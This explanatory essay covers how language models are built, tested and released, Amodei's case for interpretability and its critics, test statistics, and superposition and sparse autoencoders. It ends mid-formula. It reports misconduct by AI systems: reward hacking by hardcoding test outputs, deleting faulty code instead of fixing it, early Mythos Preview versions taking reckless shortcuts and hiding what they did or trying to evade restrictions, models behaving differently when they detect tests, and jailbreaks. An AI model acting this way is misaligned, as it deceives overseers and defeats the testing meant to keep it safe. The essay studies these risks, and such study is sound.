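# Whether AI developers can understand their models before releasing them

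## How AI models are made, tested and released without being fully understood

A large language model is a computer program that continues text by calculating which words are likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, as do agents, which write code, operate other software and work through long tasks with little supervision. The companies that build the models can record every number a model computes, but they can explain only a small part of what the numbers do. Interpretability research tries to close this gap by explaining a model's behaviour through what happens inside it. The practical question is whether developers have the methods and the time to understand a model well enough before they deploy it.

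### How a model computes an answer

A model consists of a list of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed recipe for doing arithmetic with them, called the architecture. A single modern system has hundreds of billions of parameters, according to Jeffrey in *AI researchers are now studying LLMs as if they were living organisms*. Nearly all current language models use some version of the transformer architecture.

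The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and swaps each token for a list of several thousand numbers. That list is the beginning of the residual stream, a running list of numbers that each token carries through the whole network. The network is a stack of layers, often several dozen of them. Each layer reads the list as it stands, computes something from it and adds the result back in. If xₙ is the list that arrives at layer n, and fₙ is that layer's calculation, then

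xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + fₙ(xₙ)

The formula leaves out attention, the part of each layer that also brings in information from the lists of earlier tokens. This is how the word "it" can pick up a connection to a noun three sentences back. Because layers only add to the stream, whatever an early layer contributes stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

The smallest computing unit in a layer is the neuron. It multiplies each number it receives by a parameter, sums the products, adds one more parameter, and passes the total through a simple function, such as one that turns negative totals into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Researchers also use "activation" for any number, or list of numbers, that a model computes internally while processing an input, including the residual stream. The model computes new activations for each question using the same parameters.

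After the last layer, the program turns the final list into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one token, adds it to the text and starts again. An answer a few paragraphs long takes several hundred rounds.

### How training sets the parameters

No engineer writes the parameters. They start out random, and an algorithm adjusts them in two broad phases.

In pre-training, the algorithm runs the network over an enormous amount of text and checks, at every position, what probability p the network gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is −log p. A probability of one half gives a penalty of about 0.7 and a probability of one in a hundred gives about 4.6, so confident mistakes receive a much larger penalty. The algorithm then uses calculus to find whether slightly raising or lowering each parameter would reduce the penalty, adjusts them all accordingly, and moves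 on to more text. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview describes the text used as a mix of public material from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models.

After pre-training, a network continues text with whatever is likely to come next, so it may well respond to a question with five more questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers train it on examples of good answers and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more probable. The grader can be a person, another model or an automatic check, such as a test of whether code runs.

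Both phases usually score only the network's output and ignore how it was produced. Suppose the task is to repair a faulty program so that it passes ten tests. One attempt fixes the fault. Another adds code that returns the expected result for each of the ten test inputs, without fixing the fault. If the grader only counts passes, both attempts earn the same score, and the algorithm strengthens whatever computation produced them. Researchers call the second approach reward hacking, and Anthropic saw forms of it while training Mythos Preview. A good score is therefore weak evidence about which procedure a model has learned.

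### What developers know and what they do not

Developers know a model's architecture, which they chose, and its training objective. They also hold the training data, though nobody could read more than a small fraction of it. They have the final value of every parameter and can record every activation on any input, a kind of access no neuroscientist has ever had to a brain.

Developers lack a description, at a level a person can use, of what all of a model's parameters compute together. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei borrowed a phrase from his Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah, that such systems are "grown more than they are built". Developers set the conditions, and the mechanisms emerge in training.

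One of Amodei's examples, the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", shows the difference. An ordinary program to answer it might hold two tables, one matching cities to states and one matching states to capitals. It looks up Dallas and finds Texas, then looks up Texas and prints Austin. Anyone who reads code can explain that answer and predict what the program will do with inputs nobody has tried. It will print Austin for Houston too, provided Houston is in the first table, and it will fail for any city that is missing. If somebody mistyped the capital of Texas, the program will give the same wrong answer for every Texan city, and one correction will fix them all.

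A language model also answers "Austin". The question is split into about ten tokens, each layer adds its numbers to the residual stream, and at the end "Austin" has the highest probability. Developers can inspect every multiplication. In an illustrative model with 100 layers and 10,000 numbers per token, the residual stream alone produces a million numbers for each token, or about ten million for the question. None of them is labeled "Texas". The model may have computed the state first, as the program did, or it may have learned a loose association between Dallas and Austin from the many sentences that mention both. Both procedures give the same answer here, but they might give different answers about an obscure town.

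In the Dallas example, researchers at Anthropic found an intermediate step that stands for Texas. But Amodei wrote that they had found only a small number of such pathways, by hand, and expected a model to contain millions. Examining neurons one at a time also reveals limited information, in part because networks appear to store more concepts than they have neurons by using overlapping patterns of activity, which researchers call superposition.

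Developers also do not know how a model will act on inputs they have not tested. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts that are twenty tokens long. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones for any testing programme to cover. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic generated tens or hundreds of thousands of targeted test transcripts, which took a large effort but covered a tiny fraction of what users could type. The lookup program's programmer cannot test every input either, but can read the code to see how the program will handle the rest. A model's developer has to extrapolate from tested inputs to untested ones without knowing whether the model uses the same procedure for both. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into getting past its safeguards, are a familiar example. Amodei pointed out that the only way to learn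 that a jailbreak exists is to find it.

Developers don't understand the details, but they do understand a good deal about the general principles. Amodei draws comparisons with economies and snowflakes, whose general laws people know well enough, though particular cases are still hard to predict or explain.

### Testing from outside and from inside

In black-box testing, a tester judges a model only by its inputs and outputs. The tester might give an agent a simulated company network, tell it to leave certain files untouched, and see whether it obeys. Anyone with an account can do some testing of this kind. In white-box testing, the tester also uses the model's internals, either recording activations during the same exercise or repeating it with altered activations to see what changes. This requires the model's parameters, which the leading companies mostly keep private.

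Anthropic used both behavioural tests and white-box methods on Mythos Preview. The behavioural tests included fixed sets of prompts and long simulated conversations conducted by another model. The white-box methods included splitting activations into recognisable concepts and suppressing a concept to see how the model's behaviour changed.

Many current models also write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. People can read this output without access to the model's activations. Jeffrey reports that researchers reading chains of thought have found models describing their own cheating, such as deleting faulty code instead of fixing it. However, the network can compute things that never appear in its chain of thought.

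### From training to release

Mythos Preview is a convenient model to follow through the remaining stages, because Anthropic described them at length.

During training, a developer saves copies of the model's parameters, called snapshots, and may also keep special versions. Anthropic's special versions included a "helpful only" model without safeguards, which it used in some of its risk assessments. Each test result describes the snapshot tested. Most of Anthropic's published results for Mythos Preview came from the final snapshot, but some of the most serious behaviour it reported came from earlier ones.

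A developer's own staff are usually the first to use a new model in earnest, a stage known as internal deployment. Anthropic had allowed this for previous models as soon as a snapshot looked ready on the tests it ran during training. Mythos Preview showed such strong capabilities in training that the company first limited it to a small group for 24 hours, while specialists in alignment, interpretability and security ran roughly a dozen assessments in parallel. They were checking the model for misalignment, a tendency to pursue goals or take actions that the developer did not intend, before it got access to the company's own infrastructure. They found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, and Anthropic opened the model to its staff on 24 February 2026.

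Internal use then revealed more than the 24-hour review had. Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions, in which the model took reckless shortcuts to finish a task and at times tried to obscure what it had done. The review had missed the most concerning of these behaviours, partly because they were rare. Attempts to get around restrictions appeared in fewer than one in 10,000 of the model's responses in monitored internal use, and a small group working for a day does not produce enough long, varied sessions to encounter many of them. Anthropic adjusted the training several times in response to the incidents, so staff were using the model while its developers were still changing it.

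Outside groups, including government organisations, also tested Mythos Preview for risks such as cyberattacks, loss of control and weapons. On 7 April, six weeks after internal use began, Anthropic published the model's system card, a report on its tests and risks. A system card normally accompanies a general release, but Anthropic judged the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws too dangerous to make available to everyone, so it gave access only to partners who would use the model for defence. It also urged those partners not to let the model act freely where a reckless action could cause harm that was hard to reverse.

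By the autumn Anthropic was releasing its strongest models in two forms. Anthropic explained in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), dated 9 November, that the two are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strict safeguards around cybersecurity and biology, but organisations must apply for Mythos. Three outside bodies, the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR, tested the underlying model before release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The safeguards include classifiers, which are separate programs that screen for dangerous requests. When they block a request to Fable, an older Claude model answers instead.

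Once a model is public, its developer can watch for misuse and failures, tighten or loosen the classifiers, restrict accounts or withdraw the model without understanding the network any better than before. A developer that publishes the model's parameters gives up most of this control because it cannot recall the copies.

### Two meanings of "before deployment"

"Before deployment" can mean before the public gets a model or before the developer's own staff do, and a test done before public release may come months after staff start using the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 uses "pre-deployment evaluations" to mean evaluations before public release, and it includes findings from monitoring the model's use inside the company. The 24-hour review of Mythos Preview came before internal deployment. Anthropic continued this practice after that model,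 and its *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on review before internal deployment and a detailed appendix on how the company monitors internal use.

The distinction matters more as companies use unreleased models in their own research. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's use of AI to speed up its research and development, and published the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessment covered internal models codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training runs ended in July, August–September and September–October respectively, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have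 been without AI. These self-reports came from informal polls and interviews, so the figure deserves little weight, but they do show that people were relying on the model for real work. According to *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz's (2026) commentary on the system card, the version released to the public on 9 November was a variant of Model 3, while Model 4 was internal. Anthropic largely controls what outsiders learn about this stage, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

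Testing a model before public release can protect customers and everyone affected by their use of it, but it comes too late for anything the model does earlier, on the developer's own network or in the code of its successor. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that Anthropic had long favoured mandatory risk assessments for commercially released models. He now proposes requiring assessments earlier. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, developers of frontier models would have to assess the risks before internal deployment, and even before training begins. Before training, there is no model to test or inspect, so an assessment can draw only on the plans for the new model and what its developer understands about previous ones.

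## The argument for understanding models before release, and its critics

To judge a model before using it, a developer needs some understanding of how such models work. In his April 2025 essay, Anthropic CEO Amodei argued that AI companies understand too little and may not have time to learn enough. His argument has four premises, some stronger than others.

### Amodei's four premises

The argument is that training grows a model's mechanisms without anyone designing them, so developers cannot meaningfully predict unintended harmful behaviour and struggle to rule it out. Amodei added that this opacity hides evidence of danger. As long as nobody can observe a model planning to deceive, the debate depends on theoretical arguments, which some people find compelling and others laughable.

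The next premise is that tests of behaviour cannot rule out deception. Amodei compared them to looking for terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists. The answers are somewhat informative, but terrorists have the most reason to lie. Training makes this problem worse because it usually scores only outputs, so it rewards a model for looking well behaved, whatever its reason for behaving that way.

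Amodei therefore wanted interpretability to act as an independent check. Machine-learning researchers keep some examples out of training for testing, because a model's score on examples it has trained on is a poor guide to how it will do on new ones. He recommended treating the results of internal inspections with the same care. If a developer trained a model until a deception detector stopped reacting, the training might have removed the deception or changed it into a form the detector misses. Even without such training, a developer who repeatedly inspects and adjusts a model gradually makes the check less independent.

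In April 2025 Amodei acknowledged that the evidence for deception was thin. Experiments had shown models lying after somewhat artificial training, but he knew of no solid evidence of models deceiving people to gain power in realistic conditions. The later incidents with early versions of Mythos Preview come closer to such evidence, though the model was trying to finish tasks, not to gain power. Anthropic learned of them by monitoring the model's behaviour. Bad behaviour can therefore reveal deception, but the argument for understanding models before release requires only that good behaviour cannot rule it out.

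The remaining premises are about timing. Amodei thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. They would be central to the economy and national security, and so autonomous that he considered it "basically unacceptable" for people to have no idea how they work. He hoped for a "brain scan" for models that would have a high probability of finding many kinds of problem, including tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses that jailbreaks could exploit. A developer would scan a model, train it further to fix any problems, and scan it again. He said he would bet strongly on interpretability reaching this point within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. On these dates, the powerful systems would arrive three to nine years before the scan.

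Amodei concluded from this that interpretability had to speed up. He did not ask companies to hold back every model until they understood it. He thought it was too early for laws to require "brain scans" of models, because nobody could yet say what those laws should require, and he doubted that any slowdown was possible given the economic value of AI. He also wrote that each partial advance would help. His premises support a rule against releasing models that developers do not understand only if waiting would do less harm than going ahead. He comes closer to making that claim in his 2026 essays, where he calls for slower development at the frontier.

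### The target for 2027

The essay also set out Anthropic's goal of reaching the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. This is hard to reconcile with a wait of 5 to 10 years for the brain scan unless the 2027 goal is easier. Perhaps it is easier because it concerns most problems in the models of that time, while the scan has to work on very advanced systems.

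The wording makes the goal difficult to check. "By 2027" could mean before the year starts or before it ends, and "reliably" has no numerical threshold. "Most" is harder still to check, because it requires knowing how many problems a model has. Researchers can estimate the share a method finds by planting faults in a model and counting how many it detects, though planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones.

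Some press coverage overstated the target. TAG24's *How artificial intelligence "thinks" is a mystery*, from May 2025, reported that Amodei expected the key to "fully deciphering AI" within two years, which he had not promised. The article also quoted Anh Nguyen of Auburn University, who agreed that interpretability could reliably detect biases and harmful intentions by 2027, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who compared understanding an entire language model to fully understanding the human brain. Nanda has separately doubted that interpretability will reliably detect deception.

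Researchers in the wider field had lower expectations on a related question. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 912 respondents judged how likely it was that users of typical leading systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for the systems' choices. Only 20% gave this better than even odds, and the median answer was "unlikely", meaning a probability of 10–40%. The question was about explanations that a system gives to its users, so specialists could still succeed by examining a system's internals where these explanations fail. Respondents also answered before most of the work on tracing computations inside language models.

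### Four standards of understanding

People who disagree about whether a model must be "understood" often have different standards in mind. For example, a company might want to use an AI agent to maintain its software, but require that the agent never delete the backups.

Predicting a model's behaviour on kinds of input that have been tested requires no knowledge of its internals. For example, a tester gives an agent thousands of maintenance tasks, counts how often it deletes a backup, and expects about the same rate on similar tasks.

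**Explaining one output.** When an engineer asks why the agent deleted a backup, a good explanation identifies the computation responsible and makes a prediction the engineer can check, such as that the agent would have kept the folder if its name had not contained the word "old". The Texas step in the Dallas question is an explanation of this kind. The law sometimes requires such explanations. Amodei gave the example of mortgage assessments, where rules requiring explainable decisions prevent the use of AI models. But an explanation of one deletion may not apply to the next.

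**Detecting named faults.** Investigators list possible faults, such as a tendency to get around restrictions or a hidden trigger that sets off bad behaviour, and look for each one before the model has done any damage. This is the standard behind the brain scan and the 2027 target. It doesn't require a full explanation of the model, just as a doctor can find a tumour without knowing how the brain produces thoughts. Its weakness is that investigators don't look for faults that aren't on the list.

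**Bounding behaviour on all inputs.** The company wants a guarantee that, whatever anyone types, the agent will never delete a backup, or will do so no more often than a stated rate. The lookup program for state capitals meets this standard.

A developer can meet one standard without meeting the others. It could fully explain a single deletion without knowing how often the model fails, or measure a low failure rate without knowing why the model fails. The company could even get its guarantee without understanding the model at all, by removing the agent's permission to delete files in the backup folder. That works because deleting a file in that folder is easy to define and block, whereas misleading the user is hard to define or block.

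### What 10,000 clean tests show

Most evidence about released models consists of tests, so it matters how much a clean record proves. The easiest case is one in which every test has the same unknown probability p of failure and no result affects another. The chance that n tests produce no failures is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at the usual 95% confidence level, a tester sets this chance equal to 5%:

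(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. The solution is therefore close to

p = 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons, who could otherwise read too much into a report of an operation with no complications so far. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, say it is very accurate when the sample is large.

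After 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/10,000, or 0.03%. At that rate, a billion uses would produce about 300,000 failures. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but these tests cannot establish that. A tester would need three billion tests without a failure to lower the bound to one failure in a billion uses.

The same formula gives the chance of missing a rare behaviour. If a model does something in one of every 10,000 responses, 10,000 tests have a 37% chance of never showing it. Attempts to get around restrictions were rarer than that in Anthropic's monitored use of Mythos Preview, so 10,000 tests on the same kinds of task could easily have missed them.

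Real tests seldom meet the formula's conditions. For example, they are often not independent. A tester might produce 10,000 prompts by rewording 100 scenarios. If the model responds the same way to every version of a scenario, the tester has in effect run only 100 tests, and the bound is 3% instead of 0.03%.

Real use may also differ from the tests. If the tests left out a kind of request that makes up 1% of real use, the clean record gives no information about that 1%, and the model could fail on all of it. The bound on overall failures then rises from 0.03% to about 1.03%, or more than ten million failures in a billion uses. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without the test driver stepping in. Its makers can infer something about its failure rate on similar roads. But human drivers may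 drive more aggressively around such cars once they get used to them, and the test record would then no longer reflect the conditions the car faces.

Some chatbot users look for inputs that make the model fail. Experts evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that users got past its safeguards within a day of launch. A prompt that would come up once in a billion ordinary conversations can become common as soon as someone posts it online.

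The bound does not hold if a model recognises tests and behaves differently in them, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If a model detected every test and behaved well in all of them, but misbehaved in 1% of real uses, it would pass 10,000 tests, or three billion, and then fail ten million times in a billion uses. More tests of the same kind would only measure its behaviour during tests more precisely. Testers can make their tests more realistic, but they don't know every clue a model might pick up. The case for looking inside the model is strongest here, because its activations might show that it is distinguishing tests from real use even when its answers do not.

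Understanding a model's internals could also help developers calculate how likely it is to fail. Safety engineers use fault trees, diagrams that break a possible accident into the component failures that would have to happen together. If two safeguards each fail at most once in 1,000 attempts, and their failures are independent, both fail at most once in a million. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that mechanistic interpretability might allow the same kind of calculation within a single model, by separating it into parts. But two mechanisms from the same training run may well fail on the same strange input, in which case their failures are not independent and the true figure could be as high as one in 1,000.

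### Guarantees for every input

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone will never justify high confidence in a powerful system, and they propose mathematical guarantees. Their "guaranteed safe AI" has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model, and other people can check this certificate. It may be a proof that covers every input or an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

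For a neural network that controls a power grid, the world model would be a set of equations for how the grid responds to changes in supply and demand, and the specification might require the grid's frequency to stay within certain limits. One possible certificate is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that behaves a little like the energy of a marble in a bowl. The marble loses energy as it rolls and so settles at the bottom. If the verifier can show that a similar quantity always falls until the grid reaches its stable state, the grid will settle too. Finding such a function can take an enormous search, but checking one takes much less computation, so another AI system can do the search without anyone having to trust it.

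For a general chatbot, each component is much harder to build. The specification would need a formal definition of harm, and the world model would have to cover what people do after reading an answer. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that neither harm nor causation is easy to define formally. They also require the world model to include every future effect that bears on safety, and to err on the side of caution where possible. If the world model omits such an effect, the proof is still mathematically valid but no longer guarantees anything about the real system. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists the approach among promising research programmes but calls such world models hard to build.

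Another programme listed there is closer to interpretability. Researchers would extract an algorithm that a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, which they can verify. This would work for only some of what a model has learned. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* compares the model to a physicist who can write down a method for steering a rocket but not how she recognises her mother.

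The British government's research agency ARIA has funded work on such guarantees since 2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme. The programme originally hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should only operate behind a mathematically verified "gatekeeper". Its revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, May 2026), reported that AI had advanced faster than expected and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme moved £18 million from training AI models to developing software tools for verification, and now concentrates on proving the correctness of things that AI systems produce, such as code and hardware designs. A proof that a program contains no errors of a certain kind is valuable whoever wrote the program. If an AI model wrote it, the proof doesn't require understanding the model, but it also gives no assurance about how the model will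 behave in its next conversation.

### Engines, bridges and medicines

Amodei called the current lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". The newsletter Hyperdimensional disagrees, pointing out that people knew that steam engines worked long before they knew how. Thermodynamics grew out of efforts to explain engines already running, so if engineers had waited for the theory, they would have had no engines to study.

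Medicine has many similar cases. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but pharmacologists only worked out its main mechanism in the 1970s. Regulators still approve drugs based on clinical trials, without requiring a complete account of how the drugs work. A trial is a black-box test, and doctors accept its limits. If 3,000 patients take a drug in a trial and none has a certain side effect, the trial can only rule out rates above about one in 1,000, by the rule of three.

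These examples show that "unprecedented" is too strong, as does Amodei's own comparison with economies and snowflakes. But the precedents also show that building without theory can be dangerous. According to figures cited by Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Once engineers had a deeper theory of structures, the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade, though better materials and stricter inspection presumably helped too.

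Drug trials work because future patients' bodies resemble those of the trial patients, and because a pill cannot detect that it is being tested. The comparison with medicines is therefore less reassuring, since people keep inventing new uses for a language model and the model may be able to recognise a test. Every copy of a model also has the same parameters and therefore the same faults, whereas a crack in one boiler usually did not mean that the next one was cracked too.

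Still, the steam-engine objection is right that there is good reason to build and examine a model before anyone fully understands it. Interpretability researchers need models to study, and the most interesting behaviour may appear only in the most capable ones. This is a weaker reason to release the model to hundreds of millions of people, because researchers can study it in the laboratory first, though they will see fewer of its rare failures there.

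### Whether models are too complex to explain

Other critics doubt that the understanding Amodei wants is possible. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) compare AI models with the weather and living things. In such complex systems, huge numbers of parts affect one another weakly, and the behaviour of the whole can't easily be worked out from the behaviour of a part. Meteorologists don't forecast rain by following individual molecules, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron. People often can't explain their own choices, such as why they picked one parking space over the one beside it.

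The article, published by AI Frontiers, also argues that advanced models are too large to summarize fully. An advanced model's parameters fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind takes up perhaps a kilobyte, about a billion times less. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, nobody would have needed such a large model. A summary has to leave something out, and it will tend to leave out the unusual cases that no simple rule covers, which are also where many of the dangers are.

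Hendrycks and Hiscott then turn to the record of the research. They describe a series of methods that caused excitement and later disappointed:

- Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a model's decision. Researchers found that some of these maps barely changed when they replaced layers of the model with random values, so the maps could not have been showing what the model had learned.
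- A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one clear pattern in sentences. With a different set of sentences, the pattern disappeared.
- In 2023 a DeepMind team spent months on a single task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. The components they identified worked less well after a slight change in the format of the question.

They also cite Google DeepMind's decision in March 2025 to give less priority to sparse autoencoders, which had been the company's main method for splitting activations into concepts. They conclude that the returns on a decade of work have been "roughly nonexistent".

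The argument about size gives good reason to doubt that anyone can explain a whole model in a few sentences, but few uses of interpretability require that. Teams of engineers understand an operating system piece by piece, though no single engineer can hold all of it in mind. An explanation of one output only has to cover the computations that mattered for it. A search for a specific fault may only need to give a yes or no answer, along with evidence of how often the method is wrong.

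In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer a philosophical reply to the idea that nothing inside a model corresponds to a human explanation. They argue that networks contain implicit explanations which researchers can extract and understand. They hold that a good explanation describes causes and could be proved wrong by an experiment. On this view, the failures with BERT and Chinchilla were a normal part of science, because researchers proposed an explanation, tested it on new inputs and found that it did not hold. This defends the method, but it does not show that researchers will find enough correct explanations in time. According to Hyperdimensional, even Chris Olah, a founder of the field, has said that a large part of what networks contain may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

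Much of the dispute is about how to look inside a model. Hendrycks and Hiscott favour representation engineering, which Hendrycks has helped to develop. It starts from patterns of activity spread across many neurons, finds the pattern that goes with a property such as honesty, and strengthens or weakens it. This is a white-box method, and it serves the same purpose as Amodei's brain scan. They also use his MRI comparison to support their approach, since an MRI scan shows which regions of a brain are active without tracing a thought from neuron to neuron. But their warning about unusual cases also applies to representation engineering. A pattern that tracks honesty in ordinary conversations may stop tracking it in a strange one, and only further testing would reveal that.

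Their objection is therefore strongest where someone needs a bound on a model's behaviour across all inputs. If every summary of a model leaves out rare cases, no summary can support a guarantee about those cases. The objection is weaker against attempts to detect specific faults, where what matters is how often a method works in practice. Mark Crovella of Boston University gave one reason for hope in the TAG24 article. He said that researchers can record every neuron in a model, and that what they lack is "the right way to interrogate" the recordings.

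### When behavioural evidence is enough

Many uses of AI may not require developers to understand a model before releasing it. If a chatbot suggests a recipe with too much salt, the cook notices and the harm is limited to one meal. Dalrymple and colleagues, who ask for mathematical guarantees in dangerous cases, also hold that the right level of precaution depends on what a system can do. They would put the burden of proof on developers only above certain thresholds of risk or capability.

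In the rule-of-three example, whether 10,000 clean tests are enough depends on how much harm a failure does. If each failure wastes £1 worth of somebody's time, 300,000 failures in a billion uses cost £300,000 in total, and a company could reasonably decide that the tests were enough. If one in every 300,000 failures leads to a disaster that costs £10 billion, the same tests are nowhere near enough, even though the failure rate is the same.

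This is hard to apply because a general-purpose model, once released, has both kinds of use. The same model that suggests recipes can also write software for a hospital or look for weaknesses in a bank's computers. Behavioural evidence might justify the first use without justifying the others, but the developer cannot foresee everything that customers will connect the model to.

A developer can try to separate the uses again after training, as Anthropic does with the classifiers on Fable. The argument from low stakes is then somewhat persuasive for ordinary requests, but it depends on the classifiers catching dangerous requests. The classifiers are also trained networks, and their developers rely largely on tests to find out how often they fail.

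## Finding concepts inside a model

To search a model's internals for a tendency to deceive, a developer must first know which activations relate to deception. The obvious place to start is with individual neurons. If each neuron stood for one concept, researchers could label the neurons one by one and use the labels to interpret the model's activations. By 2023, much of the field had decided that neurons mixed concepts too much for this to work, and had begun training second networks to find the concepts instead. In October 2026, one of the researchers who had helped persuade the field argued that this had been a mistake.

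### Why single neurons looked unreadable

Some neurons respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call them polysemantic. The best-known example is in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google built in 2014. In 2020 a group that included Chris Olah and Nick Cammarata described a neuron in it that responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. The problem seemed to be worse in language models. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, from 2023, describes a neuron in a small model that was active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

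If a polysemantic neuron responds to both citations and Korean text, a researcher can't tell from its activity which one the model is processing. Switching the neuron off to see what changes would disturb the processing of both.

In 2023, OpenAI tried to find out how common the problem was, in a project that Cammarata started. GPT-4 read passages of text alongside a neuron's activations and wrote a short description of what the neuron responded to. Given only that description, GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activation on each token. The description's score depended on how closely the predictions matched the real activations. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, the October 2026 essay in which he changed his mind, Cammarata recalls that only about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable on the project's most generous measure. He also recalls that when Anthropic rated neurons in a one-layer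 language model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

A low score could mean that a neuron had no simple meaning, or that GPT-4 had written a bad description of a simple neuron. Most researchers favoured the first interpretation, partly because they had a theory that predicted it.

### Three concepts in two dimensions

Superposition is the hypothesis that networks store more concepts than they have dimensions. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* illustrates the idea with combinations of neurons. Neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", neurons 1 and 3 "chair", and neurons 2 and 3 "bread". Three neurons form only three pairs, so nothing is gained, but 10,000 neurons form about 50 million pairs.

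In the more exact version, each concept is a direction. Suppose a network has only two numbers in which to record three concepts, A, B and C. It can give each concept an arrow of length 1 and space the arrows 120 degrees apart:

a = (1, 0)  b = (−0.5, 0.87)  c = (−0.5, −0.87)

The network records a concept by adding the concept's arrow to the two stored numbers. A later layer reads the concept back by multiplying each stored number by the matching number in the concept's arrow and adding the two products. For two arrows of length 1, this gives the cosine of the angle between them, which is −0.5 when they are 120 degrees apart. If only A is active, the reading is 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C. A threshold that turns negative numbers into zero removes the two false readings, so the network recovers the input exactly.

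When A and B are both active, each has a reading of 0.5 instead of 1, because its own arrow contributes 1 and the other's contributes −0.5.

| Active concepts | Stored numbers | Readings of A, B, C | After the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With all three active the arrows cancel and the network records nothing at all.

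The arrangement is worthwhile when concepts rarely appear together. Suppose each of the three concepts appears in 1% of inputs, independently of the others. Only about 1% of the inputs that contain any of them will contain two or more, so the network can store the third concept and make only occasional errors. But if each concept appears in half of all inputs, then half of all inputs contain at least two, and the network would do better to store two concepts properly and ignore the third.

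Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that training can produce such arrangements. They trained a small network to store five concepts in two dimensions and then reproduce its input, using a threshold like the one above. When the concepts were common, the network stored the two most important and dropped the other three. When they were rare, it stored extra concepts at overlapping angles. In a version with 20 concepts and five dimensions, the less important concepts began to overlap first, as pairs of arrows pointing in opposite directions. A network without the threshold never stored overlapping concepts. The team knew exactly what each network stored because they had invented the concepts, but they warned that it was very unclear what carried over to real networks.

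Real networks have far more dimensions. In a space of 10,000 dimensions, two arrows chosen at random typically give a false reading of about 0.01, compared with 0.5 in the triangle. Such a space can hold a huge number of arrows that hardly interfere with one another, provided few are active at a time.

Superposition would also explain why some neurons respond to several concepts. If the two stored numbers in the triangle are the activations of two neurons, the first neuron takes the value 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C. It responds to all three concepts, so it has no single meaning. The concepts are still there, but a researcher has to look along the arrows to see them, and doesn't know in advance where the arrows point.

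### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train on a model's activations to find those arrows. It converts a list of activations x, perhaps several thousand numbers long, into a much longer list f in which nearly every entry is zero. Each entry is a feature, which researchers hope corresponds to one concept.

The first half, the encoder, calculates how active each feature is:

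f = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ)

Wₑ is a table of learned numbers with one row per feature, bₑ is a list of learned offsets, and ReLU is the threshold that turns negative values into zero. The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original activations from the features alone:

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Each column of W_d is one feature's arrow, so the decoder multiplies every arrow by its feature's activity and adds up the results, plus another learned offset. Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss as small as possible:

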